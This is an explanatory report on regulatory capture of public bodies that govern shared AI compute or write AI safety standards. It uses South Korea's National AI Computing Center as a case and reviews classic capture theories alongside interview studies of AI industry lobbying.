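# Capture of public bodies that govern shared AI compute or AI safety standards

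## What would it mean for a body that governs AI compute or standards to be captured?

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry around it at the expense of the public. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railway commissions, airline boards and drug regulators. It is now also relevant to newer public bodies that allocate computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) or write AI safety standards. These bodies need people who understand chips, data centres and large models, many of whom work for companies that sell to the bodies or must follow their rules.

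In South Korea's National AI Computing Center, the likely sellers are also the owners. The government plans a 2.5 trillion won facility with about 15,000 AI chips by 2028, and promises discounts and vouchers to small firms, startups, universities and research institutes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*. Under the original plan, state-backed institutions would have held 51% of the company that builds and runs it. After two tenders drew no viable bidder, the ministry cut the public share to under 30%. According to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*, this also meant the centre could not be designated a public institution. One consortium came forward after the change.

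Kim (2026), in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?*, gives the resulting shares as 30% for Samsung SDS (the IT-services company that leads the consortium), 29% for public investors and 41% for the other private members. Those members include the internet firms Naver Cloud and Kakao, the telecoms company KT, the chip maker Samsung Electronics and the builder Samsung C&T. Kim warns that several consortium members may sell construction, cloud, telecoms or chip services to the company they co-own, and that some may become its large customers.

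The government has not published the make-up of the company's board, but the shareholdings strongly suggest that suppliers hold seats, since private members put up 284 billion of the first 400 billion won. The first chief executive, An Jeong-tae, was Samsung SDS's chief financial officer until 2025 (장, 2026, *국가AI컴퓨팅센터, 닻 올렸다…초대 대표에 삼성SDS 재무통 안정태 선임*). The company and its participating firms will decide in later talks how to split computing time between public and private users, according to Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026), although the ministry is considering priority for government projects and research.

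So firms with something to sell may help decide how much of a national facility the public gets. That is a reason to look closely, but not yet evidence that anything has gone wrong, because private firms carry most of the financial risk and nobody took the contract on the earlier terms.

### Why these bodies exist

Governments fund or organise shared AI compute, meaning computing capacity that many users draw on, because the market leaves most researchers out. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) observes that only a handful of firms and states have the clusters that train the largest models. Empire AI, a New York consortium of universities, describes its aim in *Our Governance* as access to "computing power typically available only to large corporations". Compute is also limited, since only one team can use a given hour on a chip, so somebody must decide who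 gets how much and on what terms. This allocation is worth money to everyone it affects, and a subsidised hour uses as much electricity as one sold at full price.

Safety standards matter because whoever writes them decides much of what AI law requires in practice. A standard is a written technical rule, for example on how to test a model for dangerous abilities or which records a developer must keep. AI laws tend to state duties in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leave the detail to standards. Under the European Union's AI Act, a firm that follows the official European standards is legally presumed to have met the duties they cover. People affected by a weak standard, such as patients whose scans an AI system reads, are unlikely to see it, and it can stay in place for years before the harm shows.

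### Members, payers and users

A body's members hold a seat or a vote in it, or belong to it as regulated firms. Its payers fund it through taxes, fees or levies. Its users depend on what it provides, whether computing time or a standard they can trust. Existing legal forms arrange these groups very differently.

| Legal form | Example | Members | Payers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | None with a vote; firms and civil groups join its consortia | Taxpayers | Firms that apply its guidance, and the people their systems affect |
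| Joint undertaking of states | EuroHPC, Europe's supercomputing body | The EU, participating countries and industry associations | European and national taxpayers | Researchers and firms that apply for time |
| Public consortium | Empire AI | Mostly universities | State taxpayers and the member institutions | Researchers at those institutions |
| Self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | FINRA, for US stockbrokers | The regulated firms | The same firms, through fees | Investors |
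| Private standards body | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | National standards institutes | Members' dues and sales of standards | Firms that apply the standards, and the public |

Government agencies bring industry into their work through consortia, even though they seem the least open to capture because their officials answer to elected politicians. The members of one NIST consortium include OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as the model evaluator METR and the National Fair Housing Alliance. Members can also become funders. Partners in the Genesis Mission, the US government's AI-for-science programme, had committed more than $800 million by July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026), and the programme's consortium runs member-driven working groups on computing and cloud infrastructure.

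Empire AI comes close to the reverse of the Korean arrangement, because its users hold most of the seats. Empire AI reports that its board has 14 voting members and two advisory ones, under rules on size and composition set by the governor and legislature. Its money comes from several sources. StateScoop described a $165 million round in which the state gave $90 million, the State University of New York gave $25 million and three joining institutions gave the rest.

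An SRO is a private body that an industry runs and funds to write and enforce rules for itself, usually under a government supervisor that can approve, change or reject its decisions. Some writers have proposed one for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. A private standards body has no such supervisor, and its rules bind nobody until a law or a contract refers to them. The Korean centre, a company with public and private shareholders, fits none of the five rows. At least one American body is similar. The state agency NJEDA says it is a founding equity partner in New Jersey's AI hub, along with Princeton University, Microsoft and the cloud firm CoreWeave.

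### The definition and the three tests

A public body is captured when a narrow interest causes a lasting shift in its decisions, away from the public purpose in its charter and toward that interest. This adapts the definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), which describes regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward an industry, through that industry's own intent and action. The definition here covers decisions of any kind because a body that allocates computing time doesn't regulate anyone. The narrow interest also need not be an industry; Carpenter and Moss allow that a labour union could do the same. The charter replaces "the public interest" because people can read a charter and argue over what it means. Carpenter suggested something similar in ProMarket, with enacted statutes as one possible measure of the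 public interest.

Carpenter and Moss thought that accusations of capture had run far ahead of the proof, and they set out what a full demonstration needs. They call it the gold standard. Put as tests for a compute or standards body, it comes to this:

1. What did the public purpose require? Whoever alleges capture must say so in a form that evidence or argument could overturn. Carpenter and Moss call such an account "defeasible".
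2. Did decisions move away from that purpose and toward a narrow interest? This needs a baseline, such as the body's earlier decisions, a comparable body elsewhere, or an allocation that the charter plainly called for.
3. Did that interest cause the move? Its actions must plausibly account for an appreciable part of the shift. A motive is not enough, and neither is the fact that it gained.

Well-known evidence of capture often passes one test and fails another. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first US federal regulator of railways. He wrote that it was wiser "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome hoped for,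 not what the commission then did. They rate the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business until Congress abolished it, as the case closest to meeting the full standard. Even there, they find it hard to prove that airlines caused the policy.

The third test is looser than their wording on one point. They require that firms knowingly push policy away from the public interest, but few firms believe they are doing that. A cloud company that lobbies for larger commercial allocations probably believes that the country will benefit. The third test covers such cases because it requires action and effect but not proof of bad faith. It can also cover what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators absorb the industry's way of seeing things and sincerely take its agenda for the public good. The firms must still have done something to bring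 this about, so a general change in intellectual fashion does not count.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, write the benefits of a regulation as B, its costs as K, the loss due to capture as C, and the net benefit a policy must reach to be worth having as η. Without capture, the policy is worth having if B − K ≥ η. Capture is strong if B − K − C < η, and weak if the policy is still worth having despite the loss. Suppose a compute programme produces research worth 100 million dollars a year, costs 70 million and must net at least 10 million. Capture can then waste up to 20 million a year before the public would do better to close or replace the programme. If the loss is smaller, the sensible response is to repair it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most real capture is weak, which matters because critics often go straight from alleging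 capture to calling for abolition.

By these tests, nobody can yet call the Korean centre captured. Its public purpose is fairly clear on one point, which is affordable access for those who cannot pay commercial rates. But early service starts only in 2027, so there are no allocations yet to compare with that purpose. The cut in the public stake favoured the private firms, and their refusal to bid caused it. Whether it also moved the centre away from its public purpose depends on unpublished terms in the shareholder agreement.

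### What capture is not

Lobbying by itself is not capture. Chip makers will always ask public bodies to buy more chips, and a body that listens and then decides according to its charter has done its job. Honest error is not capture either. If an agency overestimates demand and buys machines that sit idle, it has enriched its supplier, but the case fails the third test because the supplier did not cause the mistake.

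Underfunding is harder to tell apart from capture. A standards office with four engineers may adopt a company's draft because no one has time to write another. The outcome favours the company, but the cause is the budget, unless the company also worked to keep the office small. Badly designed mandates can also be mistaken for capture. In a study that Moss and Carpenter summarise, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan examined the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw US offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 and which many people treat as the textbook captured agency. He found industry influence there, but also found that voters and legislators had pushed the agency toward industry and given it aims that may not have been compatible.

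The literature is divided on whether bribery counts as capture. One law-review essay, *Regulatory Capture*, classes bribes, threats over reappointment and promises of a later job as corruption rather than capture. Carpenter and Moss do not limit capture to particular mechanisms, so an implicit bribe can be one route among several. Their approach is more useful here because a standing expectation of well-paid jobs could bias a body's allocations for a decade without anyone breaking the law, whereas a single bribe for a single contract is a crime that causes no lasting shift.

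The Open Compute Project, an industry foundation for data-centre hardware, added AMD, Arm and Nvidia to a board that already included Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft, according to Converge Digest's *OCP Adds AMD, ARM, NVIDIA to Board*. Their presence on the board is not capture, because the foundation is openly governed by companies that sell and buy the hardware. It could become capture if a government made following the foundation's specifications a condition of public money, because outsiders would then depend on the foundation's decisions and it would have a public purpose to depart from.

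### Two hard cases

A rule can benefit an industry and still be right. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, the first US broadcasting regulator, refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. The refusal protected existing stations from new competitors, and later writers took it for a classic case of capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters. Every major group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts. The case therefore fails the second test for capture, so the third hardly matters.

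Something similar may be happening in South Korea. When the ministry reopened its tender, it relaxed the requirement to install Korean-made processors, which makes things easier for the operator. The change may also help users because, as Kim notes, many developers have built their software around Nvidia's tools, and moving it can take extensive rewriting. Judging which explanation matters more requires knowing what users actually need.

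The opposite case is a strict rule that large firms welcome because it shuts out rivals. The standard example is the US limits on cotton dust, which protect textile workers' lungs. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large mills stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and inferred that they liked the costs the rule imposed on newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that a rule can also last through inertia, because American lawmaking offers many chances to block a change, or because the public wants it. Another problem for Viscusi's reading is that the textile industry had fought the rule all the way to the Supreme Court, where it lost in 1981, so even if the large mills later came to like the rule, they did not bring it about.

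It would have been capture if the large mills had lobbied for a costly requirement that protected no workers. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture, and contrast it with corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. They think corrosive capture is now more common. Both could happen with AI standards. A test that only frontier developers can afford might be a barrier to rivals or a sensible precaution, and those developers' support for it doesn't show which. That depends on whether the test catches dangers that a cheaper one would miss.

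### When the purpose itself is in dispute

Every allocation and every standard leaves someone better off. The economist Roger Noll warned that a search for the winners from a policy is therefore "virtually certain to succeed". If observers also disagree about what the policy was for, each side can describe its own defeat as capture. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) recounts how a report by associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader portrayed the US Food and Drug Administration as a puppet of industry and criticised its presumption that nearly all manufacturers could be trusted. This criticism combines a charge of capture with a disagreement about how much trust a regulator should extend, a question on which an uncaptured regulator could take either side.

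Capture is also harder to identify in complicated industries, where regulators need information that only the firms have. In Nolan McCarty's model, which Moss and Carpenter describe, policy can then lean toward industry even when officials are pursuing the public interest. Such policy may still be better in some cases than a ban or no regulation. AI safety standards seem likely to lean toward industry in this way, because the companies that train the largest models hold much of the knowledge about them.

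Judging a body by its charter narrows the dispute but doesn't end it, because charters can be vague or have too many purposes. California's law on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, calls for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", according to the summary in LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Almost any allocation could be defended as meeting that standard. The Korean centre has several purposes: cheap access for startups and universities, a proving ground for domestic chips, and investment in a region far from Seoul. A decision that fails one of them may serve another. The accuser then has to argue for which purpose should have come first, or admit that the first test gives no answer.

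This caution means that some real capture will be missed. Carpenter and Moss accept this risk because they judge the opposite error, finding capture where there is none, to be far more common. That judgment rests largely on American agencies whose rules, hearings and court cases are open to historians. It is less reassuring for a body that keeps its shareholder agreement confidential and has published no allocation records, where the result would be "not shown" whether or not the suppliers were getting their way.

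## Why would a body created for the public come to serve its members?

Economists, lawyers and political scientists have offered several answers since the 1950s, and most don't require anyone to be corrupt. They start from the fact that few of the people affected by a public decision take part in making it.

### Who takes part

The economist Mancur Olson explained this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins something that helps everyone in it, such as a better rule, those who did nothing benefit as much as those who paid for the campaign, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. This matters less in a small group, where one member's share of the gain may be large enough to justify paying the whole cost alone. A few parties that each have much at stake (which Olson's followers call concentrated interests) therefore tend to outdo many parties that each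 have little at stake (diffuse interests).

The effect can be strong. Suppose a body that runs a public computing cluster proposes that all jobs must go through software its member firms sell. The rule would bring four members $10 million a year each and cost 10,000 users $6,000 a year each. Taking part in the proceeding costs $50,000, which pays a lawyer and an engineer to read the documents and file comments.

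| | 4 members | 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly effect on each | +$10 million | −$6,000 |
| Yearly effect on the group | +$40 million | −$60 million |
| Cost of taking part | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Change in the odds that would justify the cost | 0.5 percentage points | Not even certain victory |

Taking part costs $50,000, so a member that stands to gain $10 million should do so if it raises the chance of getting the rule by more than half a percentage point. A user who spent $50,000 and was certain to defeat the rule would save only $6,000 that year, a net loss of $44,000. So all four members file comments and no users do. The body hears only support for the rule and adopts it, and the public loses $20 million a year. Even if the rule lasted ten years, a user would have $60,000 at stake and would need to raise the chance of defeating it by 83 percentage points to break even.

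If each user gave $5, together they could hire one lawyer and one engineer, and if each gave $20 they could match what all four members spend. If a submission were sure to succeed, any nine users could pay for it at about $5,600 each and still come out ahead. But each of them would rather that nine other people did it. The $5 collection has the same problem. A self-interested user has reason to give only if their $5 has at least a 1 in 1,200 chance of deciding whether the fund reaches its target. Someone who expects most people to ignore the appeal will put the chance far lower and won't give. The money is also expensive to collect. If finding and billing each user costs $20, the collection costs four times as much as the submission.

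A compulsory $5 levy, or an advocate paid from the body's own budget, removes the free-riding. On these figures, the advocate is worth hiring if they have at least a 0.25% chance of stopping the rule, because 0.25% of the $20 million net loss is $50,000, the advocate's cost. The advocate might still lose, or might go easy on the body that pays their salary.

The result can also change when some users have more at stake than others. A university whose researchers stood to lose $600,000 a year might turn up even if nobody else did. Olson's argument therefore implies that a computing body will still hear from its few largest users, who may want something different from what the small ones want.

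### Why officials give way

The example assumes that the body does what the people in the room ask. Competent officials could work out for themselves that the rule loses $20 million a year, so a theory of capture also has to explain why they would adopt it anyway.

The political scientist Marver Bernstein thought that regulatory commissions come to serve their industries mainly because they age. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) he described four stages in the life of a US commission. During gestation, a public campaign that may last decades pushes legislators to pass a law. The young commission has energetic staff, but its instructions are vague and its opponents know the industry better and fight it in court. By maturity the public has moved on and legislators no longer protect the commission, so it needs good relations with the industry, the only group that still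 attends its hearings. In old age it defends the industry's existing arrangements. The sociologist Philip Selznick had earlier described a related process, co-optation, in which an organisation takes outside groups into its leadership to secure their support.

Bernstein's account is plausible but hard to test, because he didn't say how long each stage lasts. A defender of the theory could call a commission young if it is still strict after forty years, or old if it is lax after five.

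In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler dropped the assumption that commissions start out on the public's side. He argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". Most people now associate the idea of "regulatory capture" with Stigler, but he never used the phrase in the article, as Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese note in their retrospective, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

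Stigler first asked what an industry wants from the state. It may want cash, but cash attracts new firms that take a share. He noticed that the leading universities had found no way to keep other claimants away from federal research money, and he expected their share to shrink. US oil refiners preferred import quotas to a subsidy because they would have had to share a subsidy with every new refiner. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, and he suggested that half that amount in cash would have pleased the industry equally. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. It may also want the state to fix prices, hold back substitutes and support products that go with its own.

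He then asked why politicians supply these favours. A traveller chooses between train and plane by buying a ticket, but voters cannot vote on each policy separately, and learning about oil quotas takes more effort than it is worth to any one of them. Parties need votes and money, and industries can provide both. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries will face ten well-funded campaigns for a rival, and cannot win a majority by relying on people who each lose only a few dollars to each favour.

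Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, American states set very different limits on truck weights. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railway journeys were longer (so that trucks competed less with trains), and where roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks, and his figures show no reliable effect of road quality on the six-wheel limits. Texas and Louisiana favoured the railways more openly, letting a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

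The weight limits suggest that railways and farmers could influence state rules, but the truckers, who were the regulated industry, mostly lost. In Stigler's other test, on when states began to license eleven occupations such as barbers and dentists, more than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant, and he said that the results were not robust. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. An essay published by ProMarket for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses, with the line about regulation being "acquired by the industry" as the main example.

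Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, softened the claim in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). A regulator who wants political support loses some of it among buyers when prices rise, and gains some among firms when profits rise. Write M for support, p for the price and π for the industry's profit, which depends on the price through π = f(p). Support M(p, π) falls with p and rises with π. The regulator gets the most support at the price where

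f′(p) = −M_p / M_π

Here M_p is the change in support from a slightly higher price, which is negative, and M_π is the change in support from slightly higher profit, which is positive. The right-hand side is therefore positive, so at the chosen price the industry's profit would still rise if the price went up. This means the chosen price is lower than the one a monopolist would set.

For example, suppose a unit costs $2 to make and buyers take 10 − p units at a price of p dollars, so that profit is (p − 2)(10 − p). A monopolist would charge $6 and earn $16, and full competition would bring the price down to $2 and profit to zero. If the regulator loses as much support from each extra dollar on the price as it gains from $4 of profit, it chooses a price of $4 and the industry earns $12. The firms earn more than they would under full competition but less than a monopolist would, so they benefit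 from regulation and still have a reason to complain about it. An industry's complaints about a regulator are therefore weak evidence of whether it has captured the regulator.

Peltzman's approach also explains why an industry's share of the benefits can change. He predicted that regulators would lean toward producers in a recession and toward consumers in a boom. He still holds this more moderate view. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports his point that even rules with benefits, such as drug testing and the US financial reforms of 2010, can burden small firms more than large ones.

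### When firms know more than officials

Unlike the officials in Stigler's account, officials at a computing centre may not know what they are giving away, because the operator knows what an hour on a chip costs and they do not. Laffont and Tirole (1988) built a model around this gap in knowledge in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, which appeared in a journal in 1991.

In one economic model, a legislature pays a firm to produce something without knowing whether the firm's costs are high or low. The firm knows, and an agency that reports to the legislature sometimes finds out. If the agency reports that costs are low, the legislature pays the firm no more than the firm needs. If the agency claims that it found nothing, a low-cost firm can pass for a high-cost one and keep the difference, which economists call a rent. The agency can hide what it has learned, but it cannot forge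 evidence.

Write R for the rent that the firm keeps if the agency stays silent. The firm would like to reward that silence, but the available rewards are clumsy. Laffont and Tirole list bribes, later jobs, friendships, an absence of public criticism, and help passed through elected politicians. Suppose that giving officials something worth $1 to them costs the firm 1 + λ dollars. The most it can usefully offer them is then R / (1 + λ), so to keep the agency honest the legislature must pay it at least that much extra for a report of low costs:

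s₁ − s* ≥ R / (1 + λ)

where s₁ is the agency's income after such a report and s* is its ordinary income. With a rent of $6 million and λ = 2, the firm can offer officials up to $2 million worth of favours, and the legislature must beat that.

Because paying officials to be honest is expensive, the legislature also has a reason to shrink the rent that a low-cost firm can gain by pretending its costs are high. It can do this by paying a firm that reports high costs an amount closer to its actual costs. But a firm that gets its costs back has little reason to cut them. The possibility of capture therefore leaves the public with a more cautious and less efficient contract, even when nobody takes a favour.

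The model also adds to Olson's account, because even organised consumers have no influence in it if they want more output. The agency can help a group only by hiding information, and hidden information leads to less output. A group that wants less output, such as residents who live with the pollution from production, does have influence, and using it can even raise the firm's rent. Users of a computing centre who want more hours are like the consumers, so they might organise well and still lose, at least where the operator's costs are at issue. Laffont and Tirole assume that the legislature is benevolent, which they admit is an oversimplification, and the result about residents can reverse if the legislature can close the firm.

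Officials can also have too much information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency writes pollution rules. American law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives, and anyone who objects to the final rule may sue. Appeal courts limit the length of lawyers' briefs, but agencies have no similar protection, so firms have an incentive to send as much as they can. Wagner calls this lack of limits "filter failure". As the files grow longer and more technical, groups that speak for the public lack the resources to read them or explain them to donors, and they drop out, sometimes partway through. The staff then hear arguments and threats to sue only from the firms.

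In the example of the four members and 10,000 users, suppose the paperwork raises the cost of taking part from $50,000 to $500,000. A member would need to improve its chances by only five percentage points to cover that cost. But at least 84 users, up from nine, would have to share the cost of a submission to profit from it, even if it were certain to succeed.

Unlike the older theories, Wagner's explains how capture can happen even when officials try to resist it or no firm intends it. She claims only that the pressure affects some of the staff's choices. Some staff are relieved when industry drafts a rule for them, because they can finish it sooner. Language models may have weakened this mechanism since she wrote, because a small charity can now get a usable summary of a 5,000-page file in minutes. But they also make such files much easier to produce, and a summary does not replace an engineer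 who can spot the errors.

### When officials think like the industry

James Kwak uses "cultural capture" to mean the sincere adoption of an industry's outlook, which can happen without favours or paperwork. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013) uses the idea to explain why US financial regulators accepted deregulation before the crash of 2008. According to ProMarket, Kwak identified three channels. Regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they see as belonging to their own group, or from people with high status. Personal relationships are the third channel, since it is harder to be tough on someone you will meet socially. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this theory with Olson's classic one, which is about the structure of interests and how some groups organise more easily than others. The newer theory is about the "creeping colonization of ideas".

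Cultural capture is hard to prove. A regulator may agree with bankers because she admires them, because they are right, or because the president who appointed her already agreed with them. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully concedes this, noting that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them and that data on things like shared schools is hard to find.

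Reiss raises the different objection that close relations also help regulators learn, because industry often has information that nobody else has and is more willing to give it to a friendly regulator. This seems right, and it makes closeness a poor measure of capture. But it does not justify a body hearing only from friendly companies, because they are unlikely to volunteer information that would hurt them.

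### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Much of this literature started from the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 after years of protest by farmers and merchants about railway charges. Congress strengthened the commission's powers in 1906 and 1920, extended them to trucking in 1935, and closed the commission at the end of 1995.

Huntington (1952) argued in *The Marasmus of the ICC* that the commission had lost the support of the farmers, shippers and presidents who once backed it, and had come to depend politically on the railways. In return it approved their rate increases and kept trucks and barges from undercutting them. He proposed ending the commission's independence, and in a later exchange, *The ICC Re-Examined*, he defended moving its regulatory work to the Department of Commerce, where the Secretary would guide its policy. Stigler was more pessimistic.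 He thought that criticising the commission for favouring railways made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries, and that its behaviour would change only if its political support and the way commissioners were rewarded changed.

The extension of the commission's control to trucking is the best evidence for Stigler's theory. Established truckers got licences almost automatically, while newcomers had to show that the public needed them. According to his table, the number of interstate carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, although the amount of freight grew enormously. By the late 1960s the commission was receiving more than 5,000 licence applications a year. The number of carriers could have fallen because large truckers were more efficient, but Stigler saw no respectable argument that they were. Prices are also evidence for his theory. Farm produce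 was exempt from the commission's control, and when courts decided in the 1950s that dressed poultry counted as farm produce, the cost of trucking it fell by about a third.

The railways are a weaker case, and historians disagree about them. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railway managers wanted federal regulation from early on because it could end price wars they couldn't stop themselves. Albro Martin argued nearly the opposite in *Enterprise Denied* (1971), that the commission sided with shippers after 1906 and refused rate increases the railways needed, which left them short of investment. Both may be partly right, since they weigh different decisions. But an agency that served the railways as faithfully as Huntington thought would be very unlikely to have overseen their long decline, which included the 1970 bankruptcy of Penn Central, the largest of them.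 Peltzman's model, in which the regulator divides the benefits among railways, truckers and shippers and satisfies none of them, fits the whole record better than Stigler's.

The commission's legal purpose also changed. By 1920 Congress wanted it to protect the railways' finances as well as their customers, and the 1935 law required it to restrict entry into trucking. So a commissioner who turned away a new trucker was often following the statute. Part of what Stigler described took place in Congress, and the commission's part in it would not count as capture if capture means departing from a charter. The same problem could arise with new computing bodies. If the cut in the South Korean centre's public stake also shaped the centre's purpose, its later decisions could favour the suppliers and still be faithful to its founding documents.

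Congress then took the benefits away by loosening control of the railways in 1976 and 1980 and by opening trucking to new firms in 1980, against the opposition of the truckers' association and the Teamsters union. The commission had already begun to ease entry under President Carter's appointees. The simple theory did not predict this. The railways' case is not hard to explain, because they had come to want more freedom, but truckers were still profiting from their licences. Peltzman reviewed the episode in 1989 and found trucking difficult to fit into the economic theory. The political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), gave much of the credit to economists' criticism and to politicians who saw that they could win votes with it. Diffuse interests can therefore win if somebody gains by championing them.

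### What the theories predict for AI bodies

The seven theories lead to different expectations about a body that shares out computing time and a body that writes safety standards. For each theory, some observation would count heavily against it.

| Theory | Computing body | Standards body | Evidence against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson | Suppliers and the largest users take part; small research groups do not | Large developers fill the working groups; people who rely on the standard are absent | Small users regularly take part without subsidy or compulsion |
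| Bernstein | The public's share of computing time shrinks as attention fades | Early standards are strict and revisions soften them | Old bodies are no closer to industry than new ones |
| Stigler | Members seek limits on who may sell to the body or apply for time | Members seek costly requirements that keep out newcomers | Members with influence use it to let rivals in |
| Peltzman | Suppliers do better than under open competition, but users keep part of the discount | Strictness moves with the political strength of each side | Outcomes stay the same when political support shifts |
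| Laffont and Tirole | Overpayment is worst where only the operator knows its costs | Tests are weakest where only developers can measure the danger | Independent audits change neither prices nor tests |
| Wagner | Small applicants drop out as rules and forms get longer | Public-interest groups leave as drafts get longer | Taking part stays balanced however long the documents get |
| Kwak | Staff accept suppliers' ideas of what research needs | Staff accept developers' ideas of which risks are serious | Officials with and without industry ties decide like cases alike |

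Standards bodies seem more exposed to capture than computing bodies. A laboratory that loses its computing time knows within days and can say how the loss affected its work, whereas few of the people harmed by a weak safety standard will notice it. By Olson's reasoning, a standards body is therefore more likely to hear from only one side. In a computing body, the danger is greater in purchasing and in the operator's contract, which researchers rarely see, than in the choice of research projects.

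Most of these bodies are new, so they can also help distinguish between the theories. If a computing body favours its suppliers in its first year, that fits Stigler and is evidence against Bernstein, who expected decades of drift. If users organise, hire good lawyers and still pay too much until an auditor opens the operator's books, the problem was hidden information more than poor organisation. Wagner's theory is probably the easiest to test, because a body could cap the length of submissions in some proceedings and compare who takes part with and without the cap.

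Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Olson and Stigler to technology and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave AI to general law, such as liability for harm, as courts develop it case by case. The expectation is reasonable, but capture theory alone does not support the conclusion. A concentrated interest can use the same advantages to block a rule as to write one, so an absence of specific rules may also result from industry influence. The theory predicts that large developers will have more influence than the public, but not whether they will use it to seek more regulation or less.

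Laffont and Tirole's model also shows why a body's behaviour can be hard to interpret from outside. When serving one group of customers costs only slightly more than serving another, a legislature may do best to charge both the same price, so that neither gains by getting the firm to misreport which is cheaper to serve. A computing body may likewise charge all researchers a flat rate and pay its operator close to cost so that the users and the operator have less to gain from capturing it. Those terms will look wasteful to an economist, and some critics will say that the operator has captured the body.

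## How does industry influence reach public decisions about AI?

Theories of capture predict that firms will influence the bodies that govern AI. Since 2024, researchers have studied how firms do this in practice by interviewing policy experts, coding news articles and counting the sources people cite when they write to US agencies. This work mostly concerns laws and federal rules, so it applies only by analogy to bodies that allocate computing time.

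### What policy experts reported

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early study, draws on 17 interviews with people who work on AI policy in government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

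| Channel | What firms do | Interviews naming it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer discussion toward some problems and remedies and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials privately, speak at hearings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers whose work reaches officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold what they know, or release it selectively | 9 |
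| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns or to officials | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stall committees or enforcement | 1 |

Five more channels, including staff moves between government and industry, came up in three to six interviews each. No interviewee described private threats. Information overload, which is central to Wagner's theory, may have come up so rarely because no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force and there were few regulatory files that companies could overload with information.

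Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies and duties that apply to firms using a model but not to its developer. Only three discussed the kind of capture Stigler would have expected, in which firms use AI policy to hold back competitors. One of them thought developers weren't seeking such barriers because their products weren't yet profitable. That reason has weakened as AI companies have grown.

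No interviewee suggested that firms were trying to influence the mandates, budgets or legal form of public bodies. This is the most important gap for a report on compute and standards bodies, and it probably reflects the date of the interviews, which took place before the South Korean centre's ownership terms changed.

Most of the experts did not believe that US AI policy had already been captured. They also disagreed about what the policy should achieve, naming 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven, so even this small group would struggle to agree on what an uncaptured policy looks like.

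The interviews show little more than what well-placed people believed in early 2024. The sample was small and not random. Wei also gave the interviewees a list, so some who named agenda-setting may have been recognising a plausible idea rather than reporting something they had seen.

Lobbying records support the claim that industry has far more access than anyone else. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. They also cite figures showing that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held that year were with industry.

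### What news reports recorded

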